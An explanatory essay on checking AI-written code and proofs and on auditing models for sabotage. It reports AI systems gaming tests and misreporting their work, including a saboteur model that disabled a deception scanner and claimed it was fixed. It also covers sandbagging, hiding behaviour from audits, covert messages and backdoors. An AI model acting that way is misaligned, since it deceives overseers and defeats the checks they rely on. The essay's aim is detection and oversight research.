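Tests need checking too, even when nobody is trying to mislead anyone. Farrag's study repeated earlier research and reused its published test code. For one well-known collection of programming problems, that code defined all the checks but never ran them, though anyone skimming the file would have seen reasonable tests with sensible names. Farrag then rechecked the programs with stronger tests, which still passed 79 faulty ones. AI reviewers had rejected those 79 after reading the code, and Farrag confirmed the faults by finding inputs that broke the programs.

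Carlini used GCC for a different kind of independent check. When the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, the test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files that the new compiler had compiled. This check required a second compiler that already worked, and most new programs have no such counterpart. Carlini also warns that it is easy to assume the job is done when tests pass, and Lattner's review suggests how this assumption can go wrong. A model that can run the tests while it works can fit the program to them, so some tests should be hidden from it. Even hidden tests would be unlikely to trigger a backdoor that waits for one particular input.

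### Asking for less code

The most direct remedy is to require programs short enough to read in full. The best argument for this comes from Farrag's results, in which the models rarely accepted a bad program when given the full code and a statement of its purpose. People would also benefit, but less, since many participants in one of Braz and colleagues' experiments missed a flaw in a short piece of code even after a warning.

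The whole program has to be small, or at least all of the part that matters. Dividing 100,000 lines into 1,000 short functions makes each function easy to follow, but a reader still has to know how they work together, and for that most people will rely on the function names again. Very small pieces may even hide problems. Rahman and colleagues found that files were least likely to need later bug fixes when they came from changes of around ten files, and more likely when the changes were much smaller or larger. They suggest that tiny changes may not give reviewers enough context, but we can't tell from the data whether this is the reason, since small changes may differ in other ways.

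Some software has to be large, such as a C compiler that can build Linux. But often only a limited part of a system handles passwords or payments, and developers can keep that part short and prevent the rest from interfering with it. Models readily write long programs, which makes this discipline harder to maintain, because extra code no longer takes the author any effort but still takes effort to read.

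### Telling real legibility from apparent legibility

Whether a program is legible depends on who is reading it and what they want to know. Lattner could understand the Claude compiler's design by reading its code. But probably no single person could read the code and determine, in a reasonable amount of time, whether any line in it serves someone other than the user. Readers then need some other reason to trust the model, or they have to leave the question open until there is a check that does not depend on reading.

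Readers are poor judges of whether they have understood a program or only its documentation, since the two can feel the same. They can check by asking whether they would have noticed if the documentation had been false. If they would have, they have learned something from the code itself.

A team could test whether reviewers' confidence in a model-written program comes from the code or from the model's comments and names. Someone picks 20 functions that the reviewers say they understand and, in ten of them, changes the comments and names so that they no longer match the code. The reviewers then check all 20 as usual, without knowing about the changes. If they object to nine of the ten altered functions, their confidence rests largely on the code, but if they object to only two, most of what they believe about the program comes from the comments and names.

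## Proofs and other checks that do not rely on the generator

Some outputs, like Carlsmith's prime factors, are hard to produce but easy to check completely, so it makes no difference where they came from. Computer scientists have found several ways to make larger outputs, including whole programs, easier to check completely. Usually the generator has to supply evidence with its output, and the user checks that evidence with a simple tool from a different source.

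### An answer with a certificate

Suppose someone asks an untrusted program for the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, the largest number that divides both. The program answers 21. Two divisions confirm that 21 divides both numbers, but they don't show that nothing larger does. If a faulty program had answered 7, that answer would have passed the same check.

A *certifying algorithm* returns its answer with a certificate, which is extra information that makes the answer easy to check. Here the certificate is a pair of coefficients, −3 and 7, and the user confirms two things:

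1. 1,071 = 51 × 21 and 462 = 22 × 21, so 21 is a common divisor.
2. (−3 × 1,071) + (7 × 462) = −3,213 + 3,234 = 21.

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides every sum of their multiples. Since 21 is such a sum, every common divisor divides 21 and so can't be larger than 21.

For the check to accept 7, the program would have to supply coefficients that make the total 7, and none exist because every such total is a multiple of 21. The check therefore has a detection rate of 1, so the user can rely on an accepted answer however bad the program is.

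The check guarantees only that the divisor is correct. The coefficients 19 and −44 also work, so a hostile program could hide a message in which pair it returns. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the divisor, but it may matter to someone who collects the answers to train a model.

### Programs that carry proofs

For software, the certificate can be a formal proof. In *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula introduced in 1997, a program arrives with a proof that it obeys the user's safety policy, such as never reading outside its own memory. If a stranger's program reads entry i from a list whose entries run from 0 to 9, the proof must show that i is always between 0 and 9 when the read happens.

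1. The stranger compiles the program and attaches a proof.
2. The user's own software goes through the binary and works out what must be true for it to be safe. If the binary tests i before reading the list, the statement is "if i has passed the test, i is between 0 and 9".
3. The user's proof checker confirms that the attached proof establishes this statement.
4. The user runs the program.

If an attacker removes the test from the binary, step 2 instead produces the statement that i is always between 0 and 9. This statement is false, so it has no valid proof, and step 3 fails. The user doesn't have to trust the stranger or the stranger's compiler.

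The protection that proof-carrying code offers depends on the policy being proved. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* points out that the technique can rule out violations such as reading past the end of a list, but does not address deliberate malicious behavior. Thompson's login program could have come with a valid proof of memory safety, because accepting an extra password breaks no rule about memory.

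### Checking each translation or proving the compiler

*Translation validation* checks, each time the compiler runs, whether the binary does what its source code specifies. If the compiler turns x × 2 into x + x, a separate program called a validator tries to prove that the two always give the same result. If the compiler also adds a secret password, no valid proof exists that the source and binary behave the same way.

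No program can decide in every case whether two other programs behave alike, so a validator handles only certain kinds of change. When it can't find a proof, the compiler may have made a mistake or the validator may be too limited. Language models' output can be checked in a similar way. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, models translate material from one formal language into another, and a tool uses the original to generate a theorem that any valid translation must satisfy. The models have to prove that theorem, so nobody needs to write a separate specification for each translation.

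Another approach is to prove the compiler correct once, for every program it might compile. CompCert, a C compiler first released in the 2000s, has a proof that its output behaves as the source code requires, provided the source follows the rules of C. The proof has about eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) by the makers of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The work involved helps explain why so few compilers have such a proof.

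CompCert doesn't produce a certificate for each program, so users depend on having a genuine copy of it. The proof doesn't cover a tampered CompCert binary, so someone would still have to check the binary, for example by diverse double-compiling.

### One number for the source and the binary

*Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* proposes a way to avoid trusting the compiler binary at all. It borrows a numbering system from the logician Kurt Gödel, in which each symbol has a code and each position has a prime number. If the codes for a, + and b are 4, 3 and 7, then a + b becomes

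**2⁴ × 3³ × 5⁷ = 33,750,000**

and b + a becomes 2⁷ × 3³ × 5⁴, or 2,160,000. A whole number has only one factorization into primes, so the result records both the symbols and their order.

One way to check a compiler is to calculate one number from the source and another from the compiled program, then compare them. The second calculation looks for fixed patterns of instructions in the compiled program. A return statement contributes the exponent 19 to the first number, and the pair of instructions that carries out a return contributes the same exponent to the second. If the compiler has added nothing and left nothing out, the two numbers match. Thompson's login insertion would have added instructions for the extra password, so the numbers would have differed.

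This directly counters Thompson's attack, but so far only for simple programs. The compiler must translate each construct in a fixed way, which presumably rules out much of the rearranging that makes modern software fast. The prototype, Charon, accepts a subset of C without pointer arithmetic (calculations on memory addresses), so it can't handle most existing C programs. The numbers grow exponentially with the length of the program, although writing them as products keeps them manageable. Users also have to trust the two numbering procedures, but these are much simpler than a compiler, so independent programmers could write their own versions and compare results.

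### How a checker accepts a proof that nobody has read

A proof checker can be small because it doesn't have to find the proof or understand it. Suppose there are only two rules: 0 is even, and if a number is even, so is that number plus 2. A proof that 6 is even has four lines:

1. 0 is even, by the starting rule.
2. 2 is even, by adding 2 to line 1.
3. 4 is even, by adding 2 to line 2.
4. 6 is even, by adding 2 to line 3.

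The checker confirms that each line follows from the rule it cites. If line 3 is "4 is even" and a model writes "7 is even, by adding 2 to line 3", the checker adds 2 to 4, gets 6, and rejects the proof. A proof in this style that two million is even would have a million and one lines. No person would read it, but the same checker could handle it without changes.

Trust in the four-color theorem moved from a program to a proof checker. The theorem is that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using a long computer calculation, so anyone who accepted the result had to trust their program. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes Georges Gonthier's 2005 formal proof, about 60,000 lines long, which the proof system Rocq can check.

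Lean is another widely used proof system. Its checker, called the kernel, has more rules than the toy example but works on the same principle. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models, because it doesn't matter if they "hallucinate nonsense" when the checker will reject it. That holds for mistakes, but The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and these could change how Lean interprets the theorem or attack the user's computer. The manual describes increasingly strict checks.

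| Check | What it adds | What the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Catches unfinished proofs and honest bugs in proof-writing tools | The authors of imported libraries, including that they ran this check and added no unsound assumptions |
| List of assumptions | Catches gaps in earlier results and any assumptions beyond Lean's three standard ones | The honesty of those authors |
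| Running the stored proof through the kernel again | Catches simple tricks that add a theorem without a proof | That nobody has changed the statement's meaning or compromised the computer |
| Comparator, which builds the proof in isolation and compares its theorem with the user's own statement | Catches a proof of a different theorem and protects the computer during the build | The user's statement, the isolation, and Lean's logic and kernel |

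Comparator, which checks a proof's statement against a trusted version, is the appropriate tool when one has reason to distrust the proof's generator. A team of Claude agents recently wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof uses only the three standard assumptions and that Comparator matched its statement to the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The agents therefore couldn't have proved an easier theorem under the same name.

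### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

The clearest example of a result that can be trusted without trusting its generator dates from November 2026. A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions, and its diameter is the most edges one may need to follow to get from any corner to any other. A cube has a diameter of 3. In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that the diameter never exceeds the number of sides minus the number of dimensions, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter was only about 5% over the limit.

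Mathematicians then turned to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allowed the limit to be any fixed polynomial in the numbers of sides and dimensions, such as the square of the number of sides. The question matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimization problems that, in its textbook form, moves along the edges of a polytope. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle it.

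On November 24, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by one of its models. According to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026), the company did not name the model or disclose what it had asked the model to do, how much computing time this took, or how much people had guided the work. These omissions hardly matter here because Lean accepted the proof, though they would be serious for a program that nobody could check.

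In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts accepted the disproof without having looked at it: "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim." Researchers had disagreed about whether the conjecture was true, and most would not have bet either way, so Huiberts's confidence did not come from having expected the answer. Nobody could have tested the result by building the polytope and measuring it, either. Huiberts passes on an AI's estimate that the smallest example has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions.

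Huiberts still relies on the formal statement being right. Suppose its definition of a polytope had accidentally allowed shapes in two separate pieces. No path would connect a corner of one piece to a corner of the other, so a model could have "disproved" the conjecture with a trivial example. Lean would have accepted the proof because it would have been correct for the statement as written. Experts need to read the statement and its definitions, but this is much less work than reading the argument. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that, for an earlier set of ten OpenAI results, a reader can compare twelve formal statements with the claims instead of reading 249 pages.

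Lean also checks only the statements and proofs it is given. OpenAI's public collection includes results without formal proofs, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes its warning that some of these "could have issues". Lean may also check only part of a result. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to which any space with the continuous structure of a four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (GeekRadar, 2026) explains that the formal theorem establishes one counterexample, while the papers also argue that there are infinitely many. The lead paper and the Lean proof reach the counterexample by different methods, so the Lean proof settles the conjecture without showing that the paper's argument is sound.

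### Crash proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs about ordinary software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Trying all of the roughly 10²⁴ ten-byte inputs at a billion a second would take about 38 million years. The researchers turned existing tests into theorems about every input up to a size limit.

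EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved a theorem for each of 239 test programs that any input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failure of the program's built-in sanity checks. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the theorem false.

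Smith (2026) gives the length as 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026) speaks of a billion lines in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Reading even 180 million lines at 300 lines an hour would take one person about 300 years of full-time work. If Claude had made mistakes or tried to cheat in those lines, the kernel should have rejected the proof, so nobody has to read them or know much about Claude.

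The theorems describe the compiled binary, not the source code. This means the compiler does not have to be trusted, because any memory error it introduced would have made the theorems false. But the proofs cover only binaries for RISC-V, a type of processor that few desktop computers use. Compiling the same library for an ordinary PC produces a different binary, which the proofs do not cover.

The proofs also assume that the program is single-threaded (it does one thing at a time), that it has a fixed amount of memory, and that Linux behaves according to a particular model. They cover the parts of each library that the test programs use. Within those limits, they are much stronger evidence than fuzzing, but only about crashes and similar errors, so a compression library that secretly kept a copy of every file could still pass.

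### What a proof assumes about the machine

A proof about a program applies to a mathematical model of the program and the machine it runs on. The Ethereum Foundation examined a claim of formal verification for SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The announcement by SP1's makers listed assumptions that are standard for such work, such as the correctness of Lean's kernel and of their translation of the official RISC-V specification. It also listed less common assumptions, including the correctness of certain lookup tables. An error in any of these could undermine the guarantee even if every step of the proof is valid.

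Testing can find problems that the formal model leaves out. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes an experiment in which Claude spent a night fuzzing a formally verified compression library. The experimenter had removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not assume the code had no bugs and give up. The compiler researcher John Regehr, posting as regehr (2026), said the fuzzing had found "real problems" and compared it with his team's fuzzing of CompCert about 15 years earlier, which found errors in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover.

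Thompson's attack could also reach the proof checker, because a compiler turns the checker's source code into a binary. A corrupted compiler could produce a checker that behaves normally except that it accepts one particular false theorem. A second checker is a good defense, and it is easier to use than a second compiler because each checker should return just yes or no, which makes the results easy to compare. Lean has at least one other complete checker, which can verify all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Comparator currently uses only the official kernel, although its developers plan to support others.

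### A correct proof of a weak specification

A faulty checker or processor would affect the proof of any theorem, but for most software a faulty specification is probably a bigger worry. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. The specification requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0, even for the list 5, 3, 7, meets that specification, so the verifier correctly accepts the proof.

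Strengthening the specification takes more care than one might expect:

| Specification of the result | A program that meets it | Result for 5, 3, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0 | Always return 0 | 0 |
| At least as large as every number in the list | Return the largest number plus 1 | 8 |
| At least as large as every number in the list, and in the list | Return the largest number | 7 |

A reader who sees only that a program was "verified" cannot know which specification it met. Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny by following an earlier team's method. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on one set of 164 problems, with ten attempts at each. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs contained any formal statement of what the result should be. For the rest, acceptance established basic properties, such as that the program would finish. Vempaty and colleagues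 object to reporting the acceptance rate as if it measured correctness. They don't blame the earlier method, whose instructions never asked for formal statements of the result.

They also tested their own system, which ties every program to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs on one set of Rust problems and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may have come from faulty tests or tools, but weak specifications are the most likely explanation for many.

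A valid proof has a detection rate d of 1 for defects that violate the specification and 0 for defects that the specification doesn't cover. A hostile generator can exploit this by putting the harm in behavior the specification doesn't cover. A rule that login must accept only the password stored for the account would have ruled out Thompson's extra password, but it would not stop a login program from also sending each password to a stranger. Similarly, a model could prove that `delete_account` prevents the user from logging in even if the company still has the user's data.

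People can test a specification before relying on it. Vempaty and colleagues describe one method, which turns the specification into a small program and gives it both right and wrong answers. A specification that accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7 is too weak. The test catches only the kinds of wrong answer that somebody thought to include.

Writing good specifications may now be the hardest part of the work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Their employer sells verification services, but the results of Vempaty and colleagues also support this view. If the same model writes the program, the proof and the specification, a reader has to inspect the specification as skeptically as any other output of that model. The specification is usually much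 shorter than the program, so a person has a realistic chance of reading all of it.

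## Gathering evidence about the generator itself

A proof covers only what its specification states, and most of what people ask language models to produce has no complete specification. People who use that output must therefore trust the model in part, and need evidence about p, the chance that the generator made something harmful. Industries that depend on software tools faced a simpler version of this problem long before language models.

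### How aviation qualifies its tools

Under DO-178C (2011), the main standard for software on civil aircraft, developers verify their software by reviewing, analyzing and testing it. If they use a tool to drop or automate one of these steps, and nobody will verify the tool's output, they must first *qualify* the tool. This means showing that it gives at least as much confidence as the step it replaces. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out the evidence they need.

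The amount of evidence depends on how bad a failure of the aircraft's software would be and on what a mistake by the tool could do. Suppose a supplier uses three tools:

- A code generator turns diagrams of a control system into C. A mistake could put an error into the aircraft.
- An analyzer checks that no calculation can produce a number too large to store. The supplier relies on its result to leave out the code that would have handled such a number. A mistake could hide an error and also remove the protection against it.
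- A test program compares results with the expected ones. Its worst mistake is to miss an error.

The table gives the tool qualification level (TQL) for each kind of tool. TQL-1 is the strictest.

| Effect of a software failure | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and its result also replaces other steps | Tool could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (level A) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
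| Hazardous (level B) | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Major (level C) | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Minor (level D) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

For TQL-1, the toolmaker needs roughly the evidence that level A flight software needs, including written requirements, a design, source code that traces back to the requirements, and a record of which code the tests exercised. For TQL-5, users mainly have to state what the tool should do for them and show that it does so in their own setup.

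Compilers usually don't need to be qualified, because developers test the binary they produce. For level A software, developers must also verify any instructions the compiler added that have no counterpart in the source code, like those Thompson's compiler inserted into the login program.

### Why a language model fits the rule badly

A model that writes flight software would need TQL-1 if nobody verified its code, and it's hard to see how it could qualify. Nobody can list the requirements for a tool that answers almost any request. The model's weights can't be read like source code, so nobody can trace them back to requirements. In many models every weight takes part in every answer, so a single test would exercise the whole model, and measuring test coverage would be pointless. The previous version of the standard, DO-178B, allowed only deterministic tools to qualify. Qualification also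 applies to one version of a tool in one use, while AI companies replace their models every few months.

A model that only reviews code would face the lighter demands of TQL-5, but even these are hard to meet in a useful way. A model that finds 95% of divisions by zero fails a requirement to find all of them. It may pass if the requirement is lowered to 95%, but that hardly justifies dropping the check it was supposed to replace.

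The standard doesn't stop a supplier from using a language model. If people fully verify the code, the model that wrote it needs no qualification.

The qualification levels also reflect how much damage a mistake could do, but not the likelihood that someone intends harm. Leaving out intent is reasonable for a toolmaker with a contract and a reputation, but less so for a model whose makers are unsure what it learned.

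### What people can learn about a model

Carlsmith treats evaluating a model as a problem of generalization. People can check its work in some areas and want to predict how it will behave in areas where they can't. They can draw on its track record, tests of its behavior, its internals, and how its developers trained it.

A track record is the easiest evidence to collect. If 3,000 programs by a model contain no backdoor, and the checks would have found one, the rate for similar programs is probably below 1 in 1,000. The estimate applies only to similar programs. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. A good record on solvable tasks would have been a poor guide to either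 rate.

Behavioral tests can cover situations that rarely come up in ordinary work, such as a chance to disable a monitor. But a model may recognize the test, or may have learned during training what testers like to see. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks (tests of whether a model behaves as its makers intend), though it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

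Examining a model's internals might reveal a trait that the model doesn't show during a test. Blank and colleagues, for example, found a direction in a model's internal activity that correlated with a preference for cats. But they knew which preference to look for, whereas someone searching for an unknown backdoor wouldn't know what to look for. Carlsmith adds that some future models might be able to manipulate their own internal states.

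Knowing how developers trained a model can rule out some causes of harm, such as data from a source later found to be poisoned. It can occasionally support trust more directly. Carlsmith imagines training a model on so much work by a good researcher, Bob, that people could trust it to act as Bob would where they cannot check it. Carlsmith considers it very much an open question whether this would work. Subliminal learning is one reason for caution, since data that looks like Bob's could pass on other traits if another model produced it.

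All this evidence is weaker than it seems if one fact could explain most of it. For example, a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs that someone is checking would have both a clean track record and good test results.

### An audit of known saboteurs

Anthropic uses its Claude models to generate training data, write research code and assess newly trained models, so one generation of Claude could in principle sabotage the next. It audits each new model before release, partly to catch such sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit on five models whose aims the experimenters already knew.

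They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. To make a saboteur, they told this model to sabotage Anthropic and collected its replies. They then removed the instruction and the model's private planning, and trained a copy on what was left. The instruction was to be subtle for two of the three saboteurs, and to do as much damage as possible for the third. One of the subtle saboteurs was also trained on invented documents about a Claude that turns against Anthropic after seeing the company behave unethically. The two benign models were the starting model and a copy trained on documents based on the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

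An AI auditor tested the models in made-up situations based on about 700 starting instructions, then scored and summarized the transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to work out from this material which models were saboteurs.

Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the probability that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Some of the evidence was blatant. One saboteur had to fix a program that scanned AI output for signs of deception but kept running out of memory. The model made the functions that load the warning patterns return empty lists, then reported that the program was fixed.

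Working alone, the automated auditor caught only the saboteur that had learned to do maximum damage. It had flagged the bad transcripts from the other two saboteurs almost every time, but the flags disappeared when it combined thousands of transcripts into averages and a summary. Suppose 10 transcripts out of 2,000 score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 3. The overall average is then 3.035, too close to 3 to stand out. Bowman found the evidence by opening the highest-scoring transcripts.

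The saboteurs were harder to detect than they would normally be because the benign models misbehaved more than the Sonnet 4.5 that customers use. Treutlein and colleagues say that the automated auditor would have caught all three saboteurs if it had compared them with that model. The failure is therefore partly due to the test setup, and better ways of summarizing transcripts might fix it.

Catching three saboteurs out of three is good news, but the sample is small. An audit with a true detection rate of only 37% would catch all three about 5% of the time.

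### Saboteurs that hide

Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteur models to evade an audit, which they call the main limitation. Some of the models wrote their goal in reasoning the auditor could read. A model that had learned to conceal its aims might not. If it could also tell an audit from real work, it could behave well until the audit was over.

A model could also hold back effort and make mistakes that look honest. No single transcript would reveal this, so an auditor would have to compare performance over many tasks. Suppose an honest model would solve 80% of a set of tasks and a saboteur of the same ability deliberately solves only 75%. An auditor would need results on about 1,100 tasks from each model to have a good chance of telling them apart. The auditor would also need an honest model of the same ability for comparison, and if one were available, people would probably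 use it instead of the suspect model. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated auditors do this kind of investigation effectively.

The experiment therefore gives a detection rate for saboteurs that make little effort to hide, and it would be a mistake to apply that rate to saboteurs that try harder.

### Judging a safety method by its results

AI companies want models to do more of the research on making later models safe. If people could test the results of this research, they might not need to understand how a model produced them. *Automation collapse* argues that relying on such tests saves less human work than it appears to.

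Suppose a model invents a new way of training AI systems to be honest. Without studying how the method works, researchers train a system with it, ask the system 500 test questions, and find no lies. This is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest system would have failed the test, so the researchers have to explain why it would have. They need to consider whether the model that invented the method could have seen the questions, whether the method could teach systems to recognize tests, and whether the questions resemble the situations where lying would do harm.

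Answering these questions takes what safety researchers call a *safety case*, here an argument that covers the model that does the research, the computers and data it can use, and the final test. If the argument is good, people have in effect designed a safe way of producing AI systems and left the details to a model. They would need the same argument if a person had written the method. The "collapse" in the title refers to how a plan that seemed to rest on test results turns out to rest on human reasoning about why those results can be trusted.

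The alternative is for people to study the method and the model's reasons for thinking it works. That avoids the collapse, but it depends on whether they can follow the reasoning. A reader commenting under the essay makes the more general point that even if the model supplies a readable argument, someone needs a prior reason to think that people accept such arguments only when they are sound.

The essay's claim is about how much scrutiny a scheme for automating safety research deserves. It does not claim that such automation is useless, and it allows that an automated scheme might work much faster. The burden of this scrutiny varies a lot. For a formal proof, the argument that a bad answer would fail the check is short and well understood, because it concerns only the proof checker and the statement. Nobody has an equally convincing argument for a test of honesty.

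*Automation collapse* recommends asking whether a simpler arrangement would be enough. If a research model can find situations that make an unsafe system misbehave, perhaps a much more limited program could search for them too. That program would be easier to analyze and contain, and a weaker model, which is less likely to be dangerous, might be able to run it.

### Errors that nobody intended

A model can mislead its users without any hidden aim. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that even without sabotage, AI systems doing honest research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe.

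Training rewards work that people approve of, so it removes obvious mistakes more than obscure ones. Suppose a model makes 100 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 obscure ones, of which they catch 30%. If training removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 10 obvious and 70 obscure mistakes remain. Reviewers now miss 50 mistakes instead of 80, but their detection rate has fallen from 60% to about 38%, so anyone who still assumes 60% will be overconfident. Training on human approval therefore makes even accidental errors more like the hard-to-spot ones a saboteur would choose.

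Models also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine one that writes a test for scheming, meaning the secret pursuit of a goal, and saves it as `scheming_test.py`. The file name could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

People can also go wrong when they combine results that are individually sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by an AI system, each giving some evidence that its successor is not scheming. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of scheming start at one to one and each paper halves them. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If they all depend on the same unproven theory of how models behave, together they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at about 33%. Papers by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions,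 and the links between them may be hard to see.

Someone could ask an AI system to pick out the few most important papers for people to study. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the problem then becomes whether to trust the system's choice, rather than how to combine the evidence.

Scientists also make shared mistakes. Physicists once widely believed that light traveled through an invisible "ether", until later experiments corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that later correction would work for the safety of very capable AI, because people might discover the error only after they had started using a dangerous system. Their paper argues this without experiments and doesn't estimate how likely this outcome is. The shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured make the claim about correlated errors more credible, though they measured them on multiple-choice questions, not research.

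### Why Carlsmith is more hopeful

Carlsmith's essay, published a year earlier, accepts many of the same difficulties but is cautiously optimistic. It starts with the more modest goal of building AIs that do research as well as the best human experts, rather than superintelligent ones. People have some practice at judging work of that standard.

Carlsmith also separates two kinds of safety research. Much of it is ordinary experimental science, such as measuring how often a model cheats and trying to reduce the rate. People have a good record of evaluating such work in physics and biology. The rest is closer to philosophy and relies only on thought and argument, which people have a much weaker record of evaluating. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental research first and using it to improve the tools for judging the rest, for example by running many experiments on oversight methods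 or on models' internals.

AI companies will work to stop models from flattering users and cheating on tests for commercial reasons, because a model that does these things is also a bad programmer and business adviser. Carlsmith concedes that the solutions may come too late to help with safety.

The audit by Treutlein and colleagues is a good example of what Carlsmith has in mind. The experimenters knew which models were saboteurs, so they could tell whether the audit worked. An automated researcher could run hundreds of such trials with different kinds of saboteur.

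Carlsmith's dispute with Bowkis and colleagues is mainly about the last step, deciding what all the experiments mean for a new model. Carlsmith agrees that this takes judgment that no experiment can replace, but expects that people could do most of it for the first expert-level AI researchers. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that even small choices involve judgment, such as which behaviors an automated test looks for. They seem to be right about this, since in the audit the way an AI system summarized transcripts was enough to hide two saboteurs. But a person reading the transcripts found them, which gives Carlsmith some support.

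### Who holds the evidence

The company that made a leading model holds most of the evidence about it. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The assessment was not about hidden aims, but an outsider looking for sabotage would depend on the company much as METR did.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. The team conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. METR took no payment. It disclosed that one team member had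 declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

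The access still gave METR information that was missing from the public version of Anthropic's report. Brinsa reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

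Anthropic still controlled what METR saw. It could refuse individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and other work. METR did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on records and interviews.

The terms of such reviews have varied even within a few months. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR had the right to reveal that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. This right seems valuable because it lets readers know where the gaps are.

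Most of the key evidence is missing from the November assessment, so a reader's confidence in its conclusion depends on what they know about METR. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey. METR's willingness to publish such criticism makes its agreement more believable. However, METR itself notes that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

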